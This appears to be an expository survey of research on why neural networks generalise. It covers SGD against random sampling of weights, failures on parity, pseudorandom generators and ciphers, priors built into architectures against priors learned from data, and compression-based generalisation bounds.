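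The same toy model lets us compare training with random sampling. Suppose the six starting weights come from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 instead of all being zero. After training, the output for the fifth example still averages 0.8, but it has a standard deviation of 1.1 and the wrong sign 23% of the time. Drawing weights from that bell curve and keeping only those that fit the four examples gives exactly the same distribution of outputs. So for a linear model, gradient descent from a random start is a way of sampling from the prior. Both procedures do much better with small weights. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, the output's standard deviation is only 0.11 and its sign is practically always right.

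### Is SGD a sampler?

The equivalence can hold only approximately for real networks. Mingard, Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained standard networks many times to zero training error, estimated how often SGD arrived at each function, and compared this with the function's probability under random sampling, given that it fits the training data. The two agreed well, and the same tiny fraction of functions dominated both. They concluded that SGD has some effect on which functions are found but is not the main source of the preference for simple ones.

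On this account, the architecture explains why networks generalise at all, and the training method makes smaller adjustments. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the estimate of the sampling probabilities relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks, so it may not apply to the finite networks people use.

One can avoid the approximation by sampling directly. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022), Chiang and colleagues drew random weights and kept only the networks that made no training errors, a method they call guess and check. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that weight settings that generalise well fill most of the space of settings that fit the training data. If so, a training method is likely to find a good solution even without a special preference for one.

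Guess and check is extremely slow. A random function has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching 16 yes/no labels and a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching 32, so these experiments use very few images. Chiang and colleagues found that guessed and trained networks had similar test accuracy when their losses, adjusted for the size of the weights, were similar.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and found a problem with the training. They produced 2,000 small convolutional networks by each method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

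| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from smaller weights, as is standard | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from the larger weights. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network labels the training data correctly. The gradients then become tiny, and SGD practically stops close to where it first fitted the data. Unlike sampling in the linear model above, guess and check gains nothing from smaller weights, because shrinking a layer of these ReLU networks shrinks the outputs without changing which is largest.

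They also ran SGD starting from guessed networks that already fitted all 16 images. Accuracy on new images improved in almost every case. Networks that generalise well must therefore have been fairly rare among those that fit, and SGD moved towards them. This contradicts the volume hypothesis for this task.

Changing a network's size helps separate the effects of training and architecture. Widening the networks improved those trained with SGD but made little difference to guessed ones. Peleg and Hein attribute this improvement to SGD finding class boundaries further from the training images. Adding layers made guessed networks worse, and trained ones either worse or no better. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, but limit the claim to training sets this small, because deep networks do well with plenty of data.

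### The same question with more data

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used methods from molecular simulation to estimate the entropy of a network's states, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. At low training loss, the test accuracy with the largest volume was generally at least as high as the accuracy SGD reached. In the published version of 2026, they report this for four tasks and say that the advantage is larger in narrower networks.

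Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the two groups disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 images, and Yang and colleagues had used many more. Pakman and colleagues therefore tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes, using networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. A network with N weights then has 2ᴺ possible settings, so volume is a count of settings. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, which gives too many settings to try them all.

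They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. It begins by treating all combinations of A and Q as equally common. At each step it flips a few weights at random and accepts the change with probability

min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)),

where A′ and Q′ are the accuracies after the change. This steers the search towards combinations with low estimates. Every visit to a combination raises its estimate by a fixed factor. Once the search visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly right up to a constant, and the procedure continues with a smaller factor. The longest run took 645 hours.

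Random sampling would almost always land near the test accuracy with the highest count. For the smallest network, that accuracy compares with training as follows, where Fashion-MNIST is a set of pictures of clothing:

| Data set | Training images | Random weights that fit | SGD | Gradient descent on all images at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
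| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues also tested a deeper and a wider network on both data sets. Across all six combinations of network and data set, SGD led by 17 to 27 percentage points with 30 images, 6 to 15 with 300, and 7 to 12 with 600. In three of the six, the lead grew from 300 to 600 images, but by no more than about one point, and SGD runs often differed from one another by several points.

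They conclude that training matters most when data are scarce. With 30 images, many very different networks fit the data, and SGD finds unusually good ones. More images rule out more of the bad networks, so those that remain have higher and more similar accuracies.

The conclusion depends partly on measuring the lead in percentage points, because that gap tends to shrink as both methods improve. The ratio of errors gives a more mixed picture. On MNIST with 30 images, the smallest network makes 1.7 times as many errors with random weights as it does when trained on all images at once. With 600 images, it makes 2.2 times as many. The ratio also rises for the other two networks on MNIST, but it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Random solutions clearly get much better with more data, but it is less clear that they catch up with trained ones.

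The advantage of training also does not seem to come from the randomness in SGD. In the table, gradient descent without random batches had the higher average accuracy in 16 of the 18 comparisons. That fits Chatterjee and Zielinski's explanation, which relies on averaging over examples. But networks with two-valued weights need a special version of gradient descent, so these results may not carry over to ordinary networks.

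### Why random solutions can generalise

Madhow and Wang prove that, with enough data, randomly chosen solutions generalise if a small network could explain the data. Their proof covers ReLU networks with continuous weights and compares the volume of good solutions with the volume of bad ones.

Suppose a small network with w units per layer computes the correct function, and the network we sample has D layers of W units. We can copy the small network into the large one by using w units in each layer to reproduce it and giving all the other units strongly negative biases, so that they output zero. The weights leading out of these silent units can then take any value. For w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, this frees about 8.9 million of the 9 million weights between hidden layers. Ignoring the weights of the input and output layers, only about 100,000 weights and biases have to stay close to particular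 values.

If each of these restrictions divides the volume by at most q, copies of the small network fill at least a fraction q^(−100,000) of the space. That is a minute fraction, but bad solutions become rare too. Networks with error ε fit n random examples with probability about e^(−εn), so the copies outweigh them once εn exceeds 100,000 × ln q. The number of examples needed depends on the 100,000 restricted values and not on the nine million weights. In general, the error is at most of the order of

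wWDd/n,

where d is the number of layers in the small network, leaving out logarithms and the numbers of inputs and outputs.

This theorem shows that the architecture can account for generalisation without any help from training if the data have a simple explanation. Its guarantee doesn't cover 16 images, so it is consistent with Peleg and Hein's results. It also doesn't explain why wider networks generalise better, since the bound gets worse as W grows.

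Madhow and Wang extend the result to data with some wrong labels. They add narrow spikes to the small network that reproduce the wrong labels at those points and leave its output almost unchanged elsewhere. With m wrong labels, the bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n. For networks 1,000 units wide, this bound exceeds 1 if even 1% of the labels are wrong, so it guarantees nothing. A network can in principle memorise a few exceptions and still generalise, but the theorem shows this only when the exceptions are very rare.

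### Solutions that fit but generalise badly

Training can also do worse than random sampling. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* studies grokking, in which networks memorise their training data and start to generalise only much later. It compares these networks to a liquid that cools too quickly to crystallise and becomes a glass. Gradient descent reduces the loss so fast that the network gets stuck in a solution that does not generalise, even though generalising solutions have much more volume. A training method based on Wang–Landau sampling avoided the delay.

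Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2020) deliberately led SGD to bad solutions in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They trained networks on random labels, then continued training on the same images with the true labels. Without regularisation, the networks fitted the true labels but generalised badly. With regularisation, the bad start did not hurt generalisation in the end. The architecture and final training data were the same as in ordinary training, so the difference must come from where SGD started and whether regularisation moved it away from there.

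Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how long the effects of the starting weights last. They trained nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from random weights of 25 sizes. With small steps and batches of 128 images, SGD fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels at every starting size. But accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the training data instead of 300 made almost no difference.

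Other training methods removed most of this dependence. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, accuracy varied by only 4.3 points. Standard, well-tuned SGD, with larger steps, momentum, a penalty on large weights and varied images, reduced the variation to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy, the best result in the study.

Even when a model fits the data, its final weights can depend on its initial ones. Suppose a model with two weights, a and b, outputs abx for input x and fits the data when ab = 1. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so weights that start at (0.1, 0.1) end at (1, 1), while weights that start at (2, 0) end near (2.06, 0.49). A penalty on large weights shrinks a² − b² to e^(−2T) times its initial value, where T is the strength of the penalty times the sum of the step sizes.

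The large networks behaved roughly this way, although the formula is exact only for simple models. Accuracy still varied by 17.4 points when T was 0.94, which leaves 15% of the difference in the two-weight model, but by less than one point when T was 4.7, which leaves less than 0.01%. Without a penalty, forgetting depends on the sum of the squared step sizes divided by the batch size. In the runs with small steps, this quantity was only 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, so the extra training could not have helped much.

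Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from regularisation that builds up during training rather than from the prior of the untrained network, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. Their networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values, so multiplying the starting weights by a constant should barely change which functions the untrained network computes. All 25 starting sizes then give nearly the same prior over functions, and training removes only the effect of the starting size. A prior that comes from the architecture could survive training. The experiment does show that two training runs with the same architecture and data, and nearly the same prior, can both fit the training set and still differ by 26 points on new images.

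## Where do the priors fail, and do built-in ones matter when data are plentiful?

If networks generalise because their priors suit real data, they should do badly on data that does not fit those priors, even when a short rule produced the labels. The clearest example is a version of parity in which only some of the bits count.

### A short rule that gradients barely detect

Suppose a rule labels each string of d bits by whether the number of 1s in the same secret subset of positions is odd. If the secret positions are the first, third and fourth, the string 10110 is labelled "odd" because it has three 1s there.

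For 30-bit strings, a full table of labels takes about a billion bits, but the rule takes one sentence plus 30 bits to mark the secret positions. A small network with one hidden layer can compute the rule. It can also be learned quickly from examples, because each labelled string is an equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and 40 random strings determine the secret positions 99.9% of the time.

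Gradient descent does much worse. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, several times as many as the task requires. With inputs of around 30 bits, it still did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

The trouble is that a nearly correct rule is worthless here. A rule that has found all the secret positions but one is right exactly half the time, so small improvements to the weights earn no reward. To make this precise, let the label h(x) be +1 or −1 and let p(x) be the network's output. With squared error, the gradient for one weight is the average over all strings of

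(p(x) − h(x)) g(x),

where g(x) is how fast the output changes with that weight. Only the average of h(x)g(x) depends on the secret positions. It measures how closely the parity h matches the function g. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so a function that closely matches one of them can't also match many others. In fact, the squares of these averages, added up over all 2ᵈ parities, come to at most the average of g(x)². With d = 30, a typical parity's share of that total is less than a billionth, and the informative part of the gradient is about 1/33,000 of the typical size of g(x). Gradient descent therefore receives almost the same directions whichever positions are secret.

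This bound holds for every architecture, and a larger training set can't raise it because it concerns the average over all possible strings. It does not quite prove that training must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that an algorithm designed for the purpose can reconstruct the parity from gradients on a list of random inputs, though ordinary training does not do this.

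The difficulty comes from not knowing which positions count. A suitable recurrent network that reads the string one bit at a time can learn the task if the designer knows that all of them do. Extra labels also help. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small images at once, each showing a line that slopes up or down, and trained it to output the parity of the slopes. When the network had only the final label to learn from, training slowed as they added images, until it made no progress. Training was much faster when they also gave the part of the network that reads each image a label for its line's slope.

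Parity is easy to describe and compute, but hard for a network to learn by gradient descent. Training finds no partial solution to build on, as with fractals whose examples all come from the finest gaps.

### Plain networks and transformers on parity

Networks can learn short parities. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with plain networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The task used 16-bit strings, each labelled by the parity of the bits in a secret set of about half the positions. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network learned to label new strings correctly, although they had seen only an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. Countless other functions fit those examples, so both networks had a useful bias even on this task.

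They responded differently to more data. When Paren gave the plain network ten times as many examples, it could learn parities of 22 bits. The transformer got worse if the number of training steps stayed the same. These are its results on 18-bit strings, where 50% is chance:

| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Accuracy on new strings, 10,000 steps | Accuracy on new strings, steps in proportion to examples |
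|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% |

The transformer memorised the training set when it had 2,400 examples. With 80,000, it could not fit the training set in 10,000 steps, but it learned the rule perfectly in 100,000 steps. The more varied data slowed training without making the rule harder to identify.

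Paren also made some of the labels wrong. The plain networks often memorised the wrong labels, while the transformers were better at finding the parity despite them. Transformers lost more accuracy as the strings got longer. Paren attributes both differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the architecture. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting, and Paren trained only the transformers with dropout and a penalty on large weights. Arpit and colleagues had found that dropout alone makes wrong labels harder to memorise.

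### Random-number generators and ciphers

Parity might seem too artificial to matter, but programmers write short rules with scrambled outputs for practical reasons. A pseudorandom number generator updates a hidden number by a fixed rule, such as

sᵢ = (a sᵢ₋₁ + c) mod m,

and outputs a scrambled version of it. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers on the outputs of a widely used family of these generators. With m = 2¹⁶, a transformer trained on one type of generator predicted new sequences almost perfectly after reading 128 numbers, even for values of a and c that it had never encountered.

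This success on data designed to look random shows how risky it is to declare a pattern unlearnable. But the transformers had to read about ½√m numbers before their predictions became reliable, which is 128 for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²². The default generator in NumPy, a standard software library for numerical work, has m = 2¹²⁸. If the same formula held at that size, a transformer would have to read about nine billion billion numbers. Training also became harder as m grew, and from m = 2²⁰ upwards it stalled unless Tao and Barkeshli started from a model trained on a smaller m and mixed in some of the easier sequences. As with the sloping lines, the network needed an easier problem that shared part of the solution.

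Ciphers are designed to leave no easier problem of this sort. Xiao, Hao and Yao (2019), in *Neural Cryptanalysis*, trained small plain networks on pairs of messages and their encrypted versions, all under one key, and tested whether the networks could encrypt new messages. They used weakened versions of DES, an old encryption standard that scrambles each message in 16 rounds. After one round, a network predicted 99.7% of the encrypted bits, where chance is 75% because one round moves half of the bits without changing them. Accuracy was still above chance after two rounds, but after three it was 50%, the same as guessing.

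These networks had at most a thousand hidden units, so larger ones might manage another round or two. More data helped when the cipher was weak. On Hitag2, a cipher used in car keys, accuracy rose from about 66% with 65,536 training pairs to 98% with about a million. But *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reports the same general pattern in later work, with partial success against weakened ciphers that does not extend to the full versions. A mathematician, or an AI system that reasons about a cipher's design, may still find a flaw, but each added round leaves a network that learns from pairs with fewer statistical traces to start from.

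### When the right function is less smooth

Nearly every learner that works by gradual improvement fails on parity and ciphers. We learn more about the networks' own bias from milder failures, because other methods, or slightly different networks, succeed on those tasks.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for such cases by learning the nonlinear function σ from data, since σ strongly influences how simple a network's functions tend to be. They represented σ as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with σ fixed, and an outer loop adjusted σ to improve accuracy on held-out data. Each round began with new random weights so that σ could not adapt to one particular network.

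On image classification, this search gained almost nothing over ReLU. Starting from ReLU, it found a slightly smoothed version that closely resembles the widely used GELU. On other tasks the gains were large. Networks with ReLU were worse at predicting a digit's value as a number than at sorting the same images into ten classes, and a learned, irregular σ reduced the gap. On addition modulo 27, where the answer returns to 0 each time the sum reaches 27, networks with a learned σ converged about ten times as fast. A single σ learned on 22 such arithmetic tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy across them, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

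The better networks computed more complex functions, as expected if ReLU's bias towards simplicity had been limiting performance. But a stronger bias can help on other tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measured how sharply a network's output bends along straight lines between pairs of examples, and added this measure to the training loss as a penalty. This improved generalisation in image and text classification and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. The bias in standard networks is apparently too strong for some tasks and a little too weak for others.

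### Tables

Business and medical records are usually tables, with one row per case and columns such as age, postcode and day of the week. Neural networks long did worse on them than gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time ("is it a Sunday?"), so its output can jump at a threshold. That suits tables, where a small change in one column may change the answer completely, as a small change to a photograph rarely does.

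Teney and colleagues tested this explanation on 16 tabular datasets. Plain ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted trees, and learning the activation function σ closed the gap. Networks that also learned a separate function for each column sometimes beat the trees by learning tree-like functions, with sharp jumps along single columns. The best level of complexity differed between datasets, so no single setting of the bias would have suited all 16.

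Networks have since generally caught up. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on 51 data sets. With thorough tuning and several versions of each model combined, the best neural networks matched or beat boosted trees. On small data sets, tabular foundation models performed best. These networks are trained in advance on a huge number of other tables. Given a new table, such a model reads the labelled rows and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights.

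The picture is less even on harder data. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 methods on 142 data sets, including some where the test cases come from a later period or from a group absent in training, such as a new hospital. Foundation models were competitive or better on tables of up to 100,000 rows, while trees and conventionally trained networks still led on larger tables and on new groups. In September 2026 the company Prior Labs, whose researchers had helped to build that benchmark, released a stronger model. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), it ranks first overall on both benchmarks. Tuned plain networks remain ahead of it on new groups, later periods and large tables, though it draws level on the first two if one leaves out tables of more than 100,000 rows. (On some of the group tasks, the company gave its model the group labels, a slight departure from the benchmark's usual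 procedure.)

People still supply the assumptions about what tables look like, but they now put many of them into the training data. TabPFN learns from artificial tables, which its makers generate with a random process that they call its prior. For the latest version, they adjusted that process to produce more of the kinds of table on which earlier versions were weak. They also changed how the network receives each number, passing it through sine and cosine waves so that small differences stand out, which counteracts the smoothness that had hurt plain networks. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) attributes the lead of the best foundation models over its own small ones partly to better priors of this kind, and partly to more data, an estimated 40 to 100 billion rows or more against 6.4 billion.

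### Shortcuts

A simplicity bias can also lead a network to the wrong rule when several rules fit the training data. Suppose the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and most of the water birds in the training photographs are on water. A network can then get most answers right from the background alone. It will do equally well on new photographs from the same source, so its generalisation gap will be small, but it will misclassify a duck in a field.

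Teney and colleagues built an extreme case by combining handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs in the same image. In training, either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, which was easier to learn, and did no better than chance when tested on images where only the photograph was informative. A different activation function could make the networks rely more on the photographs, but with enough training they drifted back to the digits.

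More data should help, up to a point. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it chose the rule p with the lowest total cost

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions waste. Suppose a rule based on the background takes 100 bits and wastes 0.2 per photograph, while one based on the bird's shape takes 1,100 and wastes 0.1. The background rule is cheaper for up to 10,000 photographs, and the shape rule is cheaper after that.

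A third rule could recognise where each photograph was taken and use what is known about the birds there. If it takes 5,100 bits and wastes 0.05 bits per photograph, it uses the fewest bits in total beyond 80,000 photographs. It is the most accurate of the three on familiar places but may fail on new ones. In this example, only a training set of between 10,000 and 80,000 photographs leads to the rule we would want.

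Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with misleading colours and small watermarks. The networks moved from one feature to another in the order the theory predicts. The test is small and partly artificial, but it distinguishes a prior that favours too simple a rule, which data can correct, from a cue that is reliable in the data's source, which no amount of data from that source will rule out.

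### Images with and without convolutions

Besides a general preference for simple functions, designers use more specific priors. Convolutional networks have locality and shared weights built in, which make a large difference on a small data set. In the random-label study, Zhang and colleagues also trained a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 units. It had 1,735,178 weights, slightly more than the convolutional network Inception, and both could fit random labels. Without regularisation, the plain network also fitted all the true CIFAR-10 training labels, but it classified only 52.39% of new images correctly, compared with 85.75% for Inception. Since the two had much the same ability to memorise, the 33-point difference must come from which of the many fitting functions each one learned.

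A plain network knows nothing about how an image is laid out. If one shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, it would learn just as well. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, asked how far more data could make up for this. They first trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 12 million photographs in 11,000 classes, and then continued training on CIFAR-10. They also tested the effect of varied images, meaning random flips, crops and blends of two pictures. Their results on CIFAR-10 were:

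| Network | Earlier training on 12 million photographs | Varied images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 6 blocks | no | no | 58.1% |
| Plain, 6 blocks | no | yes | 75.4% |
| Plain, 6 blocks | yes | no | 69.9% |
| Plain, 6 blocks | yes | yes | 91.5% |
| Plain, 12 blocks | yes | yes | 94.2% |
| ResNet18, convolutional | no | yes | 93.2% |

With enough help, a plain network can match a standard convolutional one. But the comparison favours the plain network, because the ResNet was trained only on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a harder task with 1,000 classes, the best plain network reached 43.3% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for the ResNet, which used larger images.

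Varying the images matters as much as adding the 12 million photographs. When Bachmann and colleagues left the variations out of the earlier training, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 69.9%. The same network did better with variations and no extra photographs. A random crop shifts the objects in a picture while the label stays the same, so the network learns from examples that an object's identity does not depend on its position, which is much of what a convolution assumes from the start.

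The best-known evidence that built-in priors lose their value is the move from convolutional networks to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, processes them all with the same weights, and lets any patch exchange information with any other, without assuming that nearby patches matter more to each other. Convolutional networks do better when data are limited, but vision transformers overtake them at very large scales. Bachmann and colleagues point out that this takes billions of labelled images, and that vision transformers still have a good deal of built-in structure. Each patch is a group of neighbouring pixels, and sharing weights between patches treats all parts of the image alike.

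Designers of models for molecules face the same choice with a stricter symmetry. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy exactly the same, whereas moving an object in a photograph preserves the label only as long as the object stays in the frame. A designer can guarantee the rotational symmetry, for example by giving the network only the distances between atoms, or can train an unrestricted network on randomly rotated copies. The guarantee excludes only functions that are certainly wrong, so it can't reduce accuracy in the way that a false assumption about images would. It may still increase computing time or make training harder, because it limits the operations that each layer can use. Whether the saving in data outweighs these drawbacks depends on the size of the model and the training set, and the results on images don't establish the answer for molecules.

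### Do data replace the prior?

In the image results, some specific priors substitute for data, helping while examples are scarce and becoming unnecessary later. Locality and shared weights together improved accuracy by tens of points on 50,000 images, but a plain network recovered most of that gain when trained with 12 million more images and some cropping.

Even with plentiful data, a learner needs some priors. Twelve million photographs don't determine the label of the next one unless the learner favours some functions over others. The plain networks of Bachmann and colleagues still had such preferences, since they used ReLU-type units and normalisation, which favour simple functions even before training. When these general preferences are wrong for the task, as with parity, more data may not help. Paren's transformers failed on parities of 12 bits or more even with an unlimited supply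 of fresh examples, and the gradient bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues already assumes an average over every possible input.

Another way to test the general priors is to change them in a modern architecture. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the nonlinear functions in small transformers with learned ones, then froze those functions and trained new transformers with them from scratch. On simple algorithmic tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, the altered transformers generalised better and in some cases learned two to three times as fast. But a design tuned for one task rarely helped on another unless the two were closely related, and many designs did worse than the standard transformer. On English text and code the gains were small, but they carried over much better from one data set to another.

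The standard transformer therefore looks like a compromise. It is not the best design for any of these tasks, but it is close to the best for text and tolerable for most of the others. This counts against both the idea that one set of biases suits nearly all problems and the idea that biases no longer matter. The evidence so far suggests that large data sets can replace narrow assumptions, such as those about the layout of an image, while broad ones still come from the architecture and the training method. The boundary between what the data supply and what designers supply is blurred, because people choose the data as well. Cropped photographs and artificial tables both contain assumptions that earlier designers would have built into the network.

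## Does a preference for simple functions explain generalisation or restate it?

Calling a network's bias a simplicity bias makes good generalisation sound natural, because people expect simple explanations to hold in new cases. Whether the word "simple" adds anything depends on what one can prove about the functions a prior favours. The most useful result is that any ranking of functions gives a bound on their error.

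Before looking at the data, give each function f a probability P(f), so that the probabilities add up to at most 1. Then, as Wilson recounts, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m independent training examples, every function satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √([ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2m).

The square root is a safety margin, which is smaller for functions with a higher prior probability. For one function chosen in advance, the chance that its training error understates its true error by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). Setting this bound equal to δP(f), the failure probability allowed for each function f, and solving for t gives the margin. These failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every function's true error is at most its training error plus its margin.

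One way to choose P is to write each function in a fixed code and give a function that takes b bits the probability 2^(−b). With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, a function that takes 100 bits gets a margin of √((69.3 + 3.0)/100,000), or 2.7%. A function that stores 50,000 random ten-way labels takes 50,000 × log₂ 10 = 166,096 bits and gets a margin of 107%, which is too large to guarantee anything.

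The same prior is thus consistent with both outcomes of the random-label test. The network can memorise noise, and the bound gives no guarantee when it does. This bound depends on the function the network learned, whereas the capacity bound that Zhang and colleagues' results undermined depends on every function it could have learned.

To apply the bound to a real network, researchers train it, compress the weights as far as possible and put the size of the resulting file into the formula above. Without compression, at 32 bits per weight, the version of Inception in the random-label study takes 53 million bits, which gives a margin of about 1,900%. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights. Under the formula, even a network with no training errors would have to fit into about 4,000 bits, or half a kilobyte, to get a margin that small, though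 sharper versions of the bound allow larger files.

### Are real data compressible?

The bound is useful only if some simple function fits the data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that one usually does for real data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in some fixed programming language. Nobody can compute it in general, but the combined length of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit.

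They use trained networks to compress labels. A network assigns a probability to each possible label, and a standard coding method can store the true label in about −log₂ of its probability. A label with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, while one with probability 0.1 costs 3.3. The receiver also needs the network, so the total is

bits for the labels given the network + bits for the network.

Suppose a network gives every true CIFAR-10 label a probability of 0.9. The 50,000 labels then take 7,600 bits instead of 166,096. The scheme saves space overall if the network and the decoding program together fit into the remaining 158,000 bits, or about 20 kilobytes. Goldblum and colleagues saved space with compressed convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and with plain networks on most of the tabular datasets they tried. Random labels would almost never allow this, so they could reject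 with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were random.

They also prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier can compress them by many more bits than it takes to describe the classifier. For example, 50,000 random ten-way labels take about 3.3 bits each to encode, and a 5,000-bit classifier could save at most about 0.1 bits per label. Wolpert's theorem averages mostly over data of this kind, which real data do not resemble.

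They also argue that networks favour compressible functions even outside the domain the networks were designed for. They turned tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and gave them to convolutional networks. Neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, so locality can't have helped. The compression bounds still accounted for most of the networks' accuracy. GPT-3, an early large language model, also favoured number sequences with short formulas, and so did language models with random weights.

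### Flexible models with soft preferences

Wilson concludes that generalisation in deep learning needs no new theory. He argues that a model generalises if it can fit nearly anything but has a soft preference for compressible solutions. To show that networks are not special, he reproduces their behaviour with older methods. His penalised polynomial, now of degree 150, fits simple data sensibly and also fits pure noise. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that here favours smooth functions, fits every CIFAR-10 training label even when some are wrong, and its accuracy on new images falls steadily as the share of wrong labels grows. Zhang and colleagues had seen the same in networks.

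Soft preferences can also replace strict rules with little loss of performance. Wilson reports that, on molecules, a network with only a preference for rotational symmetry did as well as one with the symmetry built in. When the symmetry was only approximate, or absent, the network with the soft preference did much better.

The bound also suggests why bigger networks can generalise better. It depends on the network's compressed size after training, and Wilson cites evidence that larger networks can take less memory than smaller ones once compressed. He regards the reason as an open question.

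Practitioners don't need to know which preference suits their problem, because they can try many and keep the best. Goldblum and colleagues found that this causes little overfitting, and the bound explains why. If someone compares a million finished models on 10,000 held-out examples and gives each model a probability of one in a million, regardless of its complexity, the margin is only 2.9% at δ = 0.05.

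### Any prior will do

The bound holds even if P does not favour simple functions in any ordinary sense. Suppose that before seeing any labels, someone writes down an arbitrary table with a label for every possible image and gives it a probability of one half. The table then takes one bit to encode, so its margin on 50,000 examples is 0.6%, smaller than the 100-bit rule's. The guarantee is valid, and the table is useless only because it will get about 90% of the training labels wrong. The bound adds this training error to the margin.

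Ebtekar and colleagues show that the classical capacity of any class of yes/no functions also stays the same if all their answers are reversed on a fixed set of inputs. For example, the eight one-bit functions from the oatmeal example have eight counterparts that reverse the answer whenever a bowl has an odd number of 1s, so "always no" becomes parity. Both classes have the same guarantee about the generalisation gap, but which one contains a function that fits depends only on how the oatmeal tastes.

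The same holds for their example of a rule on the numbers 0 to 18. With arithmetic that wraps around at 19, there are 361 functions of the form ax + b and 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The second class was contrived in their example, because they built it from a rule they had fitted to the data. But the same guarantee would apply if someone had chosen that class before seeing the data.

The bound is therefore low only if the learned function fits the training data and has high probability under a prior P fixed in advance. Mathematics guarantees that a function with both properties will generalise to new cases from the same source. It does not guarantee that such a function exists, which depends on the world and on the choice of P, or that training will find it. For example, a secret parity rule on 30 bits would get an excellent margin, but gradient descent may never reach it.

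### The explanatory gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues think the recent appeal to simplicity hides this dependence on the world. Classical theory concerns the capacity of a *class* of functions. It gives reasons to use a small class, or to trade off fit against class size, without assuming that simple functions are more often true. The philosopher and computer scientist Judea Pearl observed in 1978 that the simplicity of a class's members is "only incidental" to such results, since a small class can consist entirely of complicated functions.

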